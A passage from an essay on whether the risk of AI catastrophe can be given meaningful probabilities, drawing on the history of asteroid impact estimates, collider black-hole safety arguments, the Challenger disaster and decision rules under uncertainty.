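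But the imagined alien forecaster has already supplied a probability, and the public still has no reason to believe it. A rule that required only a probability would accept that forecast. A critic of AI forecasts may be asking for a frequency, a probability from any source, or a reason, meaning evidence or a mechanism that other people can examine, with or without a number. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want reasons. They would disregard surveys that merely collect researchers' figures, but they praise the 2022 forecasting tournament for publishing its participants' explanations, even though they found those explanations weak.

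They would still accept policies that help on balance across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible, and they want policymakers to respond faster to new evidence. People could support such policies without first agreeing on a probability. But a reader objected in a comment that a policy should also be good enough if the risk is high. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. One policy costs nothing and removes 1 percent of the risk, and another costs $50 billion and removes 30 percent. Only the free policy would be acceptable if the risk were zero. If the risk is 10 percent, the free policy has an expected value of $10 billion, and the other has an expected value of $250 billion after its cost.

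In *Responding to Threats of Climate Change Mega-Catastrophes* (2010), Kousky, Rostapshova and colleagues apply a fuller version of this test to dangers such as the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet, where scientists know neither the probability nor all the possible outcomes. They compare emission cuts, adaptation and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) by how well each would work, what it would cost, how many futures it would suit, and how easily governments could change course. They recommend starting on all three, because each is most useful in different circumstances. They still weigh costs against benefits, but they leave open how much to spend in total, so their method helps a government divide a budget it has already decided on.

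### What forecasters reply

Forecasters answer that people who refuse to give a number are usually making a forecast anyway. Someone who calls a risk negligible, or claims that restricting AI would increase it, is estimating a probability in words that each listener will interpret differently. When people give numbers, they can see where they disagree and sometimes use later events to settle part of the disagreement.

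Suppose one person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. The first gives a 1 percent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day within some agreed period, and the second gives 80 percent. If the attack happens, the odds shift by a factor of 80 towards the second person's view of AI, and if it does not, they shift by a factor of about five towards the first's. Their estimates also limit what each can consistently believe afterwards. If the attack happens, the first person cannot raise their probability of catastrophe above 1 in 10,000, because a higher figure would imply that their original estimate was too low. Even so, a correct forecast of the attack would not establish that the forecaster understands extinction.

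Forecasts can also combine scattered evidence before an event. In the winter of 2021–22, respected news outlets published contradictory predictions about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 34 percent in mid-December, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11. The invasion began on February 24. But wars have many precedents and this question had an answer within weeks, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting of that kind.

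The forecasters have a stronger point about budgets. A government that funds protection only against well-measured dangers will tend to prioritise asteroids over dangers that are hard to measure, even if those are worse.

How good a probability needs to be depends on what people use it for. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, distinguish between predicting a catastrophe, ranking it against others and coordinating a response. A prediction used in a cost-benefit analysis needs an accurate figure. To rank dangers, people need only know which is more likely. For coordination, it may be enough that everyone accepts an upper or lower limit, or a provisional figure that lets other work go ahead. Similarly, centres with slightly different results for asteroid 2024 YR4 agreed to announce together that the chance of impact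 had passed 1 percent.

Risks can be ranked correctly even when the estimates contain large errors. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. The remaining chance that an asteroid above 1 km hits Earth is about 1 in 120,000 per century, so the AI figure could be 400 times too high and still exceed the asteroid figure. But the ranking is only reliable if someone can show that the error is smaller than that, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can.

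Rowe and Beard also defend the use of ranges. They cite an estimate, made with 90 percent confidence, that the annual chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001 and 7 percent. Officials may ignore such a wide range because they take it as a sign that nobody knows anything, or reduce it to a single figure by picking the middle. Rowe and Beard think an upper limit of 7 percent is itself a reason for concern. They also warn that a mistaken or overconfident number can lead to worse decisions than having none.

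The philosopher Huw Price objects to the demand for proof. He argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. An emergency room treats many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one can be fatal. A criminal court does the opposite and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor reason like the court and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI, while Price puts it on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger. To choose between them, a government has to compare the harm of a needless restriction with the harm of a catastrophe, which again requires estimating how large and how likely each harm is.

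Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had concluded the day before that the cold made a launch too dangerous. They had no large set of trials, but they had designed the seals and knew how they could fail. NASA officials attacked the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management later told investigators that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

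The case is good evidence that an informed reason can deserve more weight than an official number. It is weaker evidence for acting on warnings in general, because people remember the ones that came true. Postponing a launch until warmer weather is also a small burden compared with the rules that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

### What the first asteroid searches had to go on

Governments did not act on the asteroid risk as soon as scientists had estimated the probability of an impact. According to NASA, Fletcher Watson published an impact rate in 1941, when astronomers had found only three asteroids that came close to Earth. Öpik's 1958 estimate was already near the modern value. Neither estimate led to a search. Astronomers discovered Apollo, the first asteroid known to cross Earth's orbit, in 1932, then lost track of it until 1973.

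The first major search began that year with money from NASA, according to *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), The Space Review's review of the agency's official history. Eleanor Helin and Eugene Shoemaker ran it with a small telescope at Palomar Observatory in California. Its purpose was to study asteroids whose paths may cross those of the inner planets, according to NASA's record of the *Planet-crossing asteroid survey*. Caltech's *The Helin Commemorative Exhibit* describes Helin as a geologist who came to the work through meteorites and lunar craters. NASA was therefore paying for planetary science, so the search is not an example of a government buying protection before it knew the odds.

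It produced an impact rate within three years. After the search had found four new planet-crossing asteroids, Shoemaker, Helin and Gillett (1976), in *Populations of the planet-crossing asteroids*, worked out how likely it was to detect an asteroid on each type of orbit and estimated the total. For objects down to magnitude 18, or roughly 1 km across, they obtained (0.4 ± 0.2) × 10⁻¹⁴ impacts per square kilometre per year. Over the whole of Earth's surface, this is

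> 0.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 510 million km² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ impacts per year

or one impact in about 500,000 years, with a range of roughly 330,000 to a million. The rate also implied about 60 craters at least 10 km wide on every million square kilometres of lunar surface that is 3.3 billion years old, which seemed consistent with the number that scientists had counted.

Later estimates of the impact rate for 1 km objects changed little. *Collision of astronomically observable bodies with the Earth* (1982) gives three impacts per million years, and NASA's 1992 study gives a range.

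| Year | Impacts per million years by objects of about 1 km or more |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 2 (range 1 to 3) |
| 1982 | 3 |
| 1992 | 1 to several |
| 2017 | 1.5 |

The number of asteroids was less certain than this suggests. After finding 12 new planet-crossing asteroids, Helin and Shoemaker (1979) estimated in *The Palomar planet-crossing asteroid survey, 1973–1978* that there were 700 ± 300 Apollos, a group of asteroids that cross Earth's orbit. Sky & Telescope's *Killer Asteroids* reports that Shoemaker used the Moon's craters to estimate that nearly 2,000 objects larger than 1 km could strike Earth, and that later studies lowered the figure to between 700 and 1,250.

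Serious attention to the danger began in 1980, when Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed a mechanism by which an impact could have ended the age of the dinosaurs, through the dust it raised. NASA held a workshop on the hazard the following year. In 1990, after an asteroid had passed close to Earth, a House committee directed NASA to study a search for asteroids and ways to deflect them. The committee called the chance of a large impact "extremely small" without giving a number, and thought it "only prudent" to assess the threat.

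NASA's 1992 study, *The Spaceguard Survey*, proposed six telescopes at a cost of about $50 million, plus $10 million a year to run them. It credited most of what was then known about Earth-crossing asteroids to a few teams using small telescopes over the previous two decades. One of its chapters, *History and Current Programs*, puts the worldwide effort at fewer than a dozen full-time workers. Cheap research therefore supplied the numbers behind a much larger proposal, but the proposal did not secure the money. The survey that began in 1998 ran on a few million dollars a year, and later increases had much to do with NASA's plans for astronauts.

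Astronomers using a single small telescope had already estimated the impact rate to within about 50 percent. The larger sums spent on later surveys also paid for identifying individual asteroids and showing that they would miss Earth. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued for this work while the survey was still a proposal. They thought that an impact by an object of about 1.5 km would probably kill more than a billion people, and that refining the estimates was well worth doing because it cost so little.

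### Which demands the asteroid case meets

The steps of the asteroid calculation meet different demands.

| Step | Frequency | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small impacts | Yes, from fireballs | Yes | Yes |
| Impacts by 1 km objects | Roughly, from craters | Yes, from surveys and orbital mechanics | Yes |
| Deaths from blast | No record of large death tolls | Yes, from models based on nuclear tests | Yes |
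| Deaths from a worldwide famine | No | Only by assumption | Yes, from dust and climate models |
| Success of a deflection | One test | Only by assumption | Yes |

Anyone who requires an observed frequency at every step of the argument would have to reject the search for 1 km asteroids, because most of its expected benefit comes from preventing a famine that nobody has observed. A requirement to give a probability at every step is easy to meet, because analysts can assume one where they have no evidence. The strictest requirement that the asteroid case meets at every step is to give reasons that outsiders can examine.

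AI forecasts clearly meet the demand for a probability but not the demand for a frequency, and people dispute whether they meet the demand for reasons. Price points to leading computer scientists who fear that a very capable system might pursue its assigned goals in disastrous ways its makers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such accounts as speculation. Reasons also vary in strength, and the models of dust in the stratosphere can be tested much better than any account of how people might lose control of AI.

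### Whether AI research could buy comparable numbers

The asteroid history suggests spending a little on measurement before deciding whether to spend a lot on protection. The value of information is the gain from being able to make a better decision after learning something. In an invented example, a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent half of a possible $1 trillion loss. The chance of that loss is either 5 percent or 0.1 percent, and the two seem equally likely. The precaution would prevent an average loss of $25 billion in the first case and $0.5 billion in the second.

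| | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Take the precaution now | $2.75 billion |
| Find out the true risk first, then decide | $7.5 billion |

Research that reveals the true risk is worth the difference of $4.75 billion, if the disaster does not happen in the meantime. But research that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing here, because the government would take the precaution whatever the result. Even if the research pointed to the low risk, the precaution would still be worth slightly more than it cost.

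For some dangers, good measurement could be very valuable. Kousky and colleagues cite work on disruption of the ocean currents, in which an earlier and more confident prediction could be worth orders of magnitude more than the cost of the monitoring system it requires. Climate scientists have proposed changes in the size of natural fluctuations as a possible warning sign, but AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent.

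AI research most easily produces numbers about what the systems can do. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that AI would match human intelligence, defined by performance in graduate exams, before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that forecast, but they consider exam results a poor guide even to whether AI will replace workers. They would prefer forecasts of things like changes in employment or military spending on AI. Such forecasts could improve policy, but they would not provide a rate of catastrophe.

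Astronomers could estimate an impact rate from the handful of asteroids found in the Palomar search, but AI researchers have no comparable sample of the systems they worry about. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls the risk partially identified, a term from economics meaning that the evidence limits it to a range without determining a value inside it. Research can still narrow the range, for example by showing that a particular route to disaster is blocked. AI research is more likely to produce better reasons and tighter limits than a figure like the impact rate estimated in 1976.

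### Numbers for a disaster that has never happened

Physicists have calculated limits of this kind for particle colliders, which smash atoms or smaller particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that two of them, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, might create a black hole that consumed the Earth. They also feared that the colliders might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

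Safety reviewers replied that nature runs the same experiment all the time. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any machine can produce. If N such collisions have happened without a disaster, the chance of one per collision is probably below 3/N, because a higher chance would very likely have caused at least one by now. With invented figures of 10²² natural collisions and 10¹² a year in the machine, the limit is

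> 3 × 10¹² ÷ 10²² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

Natural collisions are evidence that a collider is safe only if they closely resemble the artificial ones. Fragments fly away fast when a cosmic ray hits something at rest, but two beams that meet head-on can leave slow fragments, which are more likely to react with ordinary matter. Analysts at RHIC therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strange matter these collisions produced, and new stars would absorb it. A dangerous amount would make stars explode more often than astronomers observe. This gave an upper limit on the risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

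Such a limit holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. In their example, a report calculates one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does:

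> 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The result is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the calculated risk had been 10 percent, the same correction would have made no practical difference.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is plausible. One analysis of medical research estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The RHIC argument had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. RHIC had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that its safety case had counted Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it. They corrected for this and obtained a limit on the risk of 10⁻¹² per year, lower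 than the original, so the conclusion held even though the argument was flawed.

*Probing the Improbable* gives the annual probability of a large asteroid impact as about one in a billion, citing NASA's 2003 study. This seems to be a mistake, since even objects 10 km across strike about ten times as often. The figure is close to the study's collision probability for a single asteroid, which may be its source.

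For the LHC, Ord and colleagues used the formula to work backward from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the total probability has to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be under 0.15 percent. They knew of no good argument that the chance was that low, and asked for more work before the machine started.

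The LHC's reviewers partly protected their conclusion against error by using a series of arguments, each covering part of the risk left by the one before. Their report gives several independent reasons to expect black holes to decay immediately. If they don't decay, they would still be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and if they kept it, cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that argument fails too, any black hole able to consume Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

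The physicists published no probability of disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). But Michelangelo Mangano of CERN mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A figure that small holds only if the theory behind it is correct, and the chance of a mistake somewhere must be far greater. Mangano objected to Ord that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error could be applied to anything, as Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports. Ord replied that the analysis was meant only for experiments that could threaten humanity's existence. The paper gives a better answer. Nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A collider has a proposed mechanism for disaster, and leaving it switched off avoids that danger.

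The most awkward term is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. For colliders it is a guess, so applying the formula makes a calculated probability partly subjective. For asteroids, the natural value to use is the chance of an impact by a 1 km object as estimated before the surveys, about 1 in 6,600 per century, which crater evidence independently supports. Even if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the surveys are worthless, the remaining risk of 1 in 120,000 would rise by less than 2 percent.

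AI has no such fallback, and the correction matters most for extreme estimates. Someone whose argument puts the risk at one in a billion would have to be extraordinarily sure of the argument to keep that figure. The same is true of an argument that catastrophe is almost certain. If a person estimates a 99.9 percent chance of catastrophe but allows a 10 percent chance that the reasoning is flawed, and would put the risk at 5 percent in that case, the overall figure falls to about 90 percent. An estimate of 5 percent changes much less unless the reader seriously doubts the reasoning and would replace the estimate with a very different one.

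### Deciding without an agreed probability

A government can calculate the probability of catastrophe at which a precaution breaks even, as in the asteroid mission example, without estimating the actual probability. Suppose an AI rule costs $100 billion, and a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, whose lives the government values at $10 million each. If the rule removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth its cost when the probability of catastrophe without it is above 1 in 8,000. Many people who can't agree on a figure might agree on whether the risk is above or below that threshold. But if the rule removes only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1.25 percent. If it makes a catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, it isn't justified at any probability. The method still requires a cost, a value for the loss and an estimate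 of how much the precaution would reduce the risk, and for AI that estimate is about as uncertain as the probability of catastrophe.

Worst-case rules go further and rank dangers by their worst outcome, whatever its probability. Rowe and Beard point out that such a ranking cannot separate two threats that could each end humanity, even if one is far more likely. It also needs a rule for excluding far-fetched outcomes such as alien invasion. Price's principle is more moderate because it lowers the required probability as the stakes rise but doesn't remove it. He suggests that the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species should be, at most, roughly the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, though it is unclear what in AI corresponds to a flight. He acknowledges the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that someone could block any activity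 by claiming a large enough disaster, and replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. That reply depends on estimates that critics reject. Anyone applying a worst-case rule also has to consider the worst outcome of the precaution itself, including a disaster that more capable AI might have helped to prevent.
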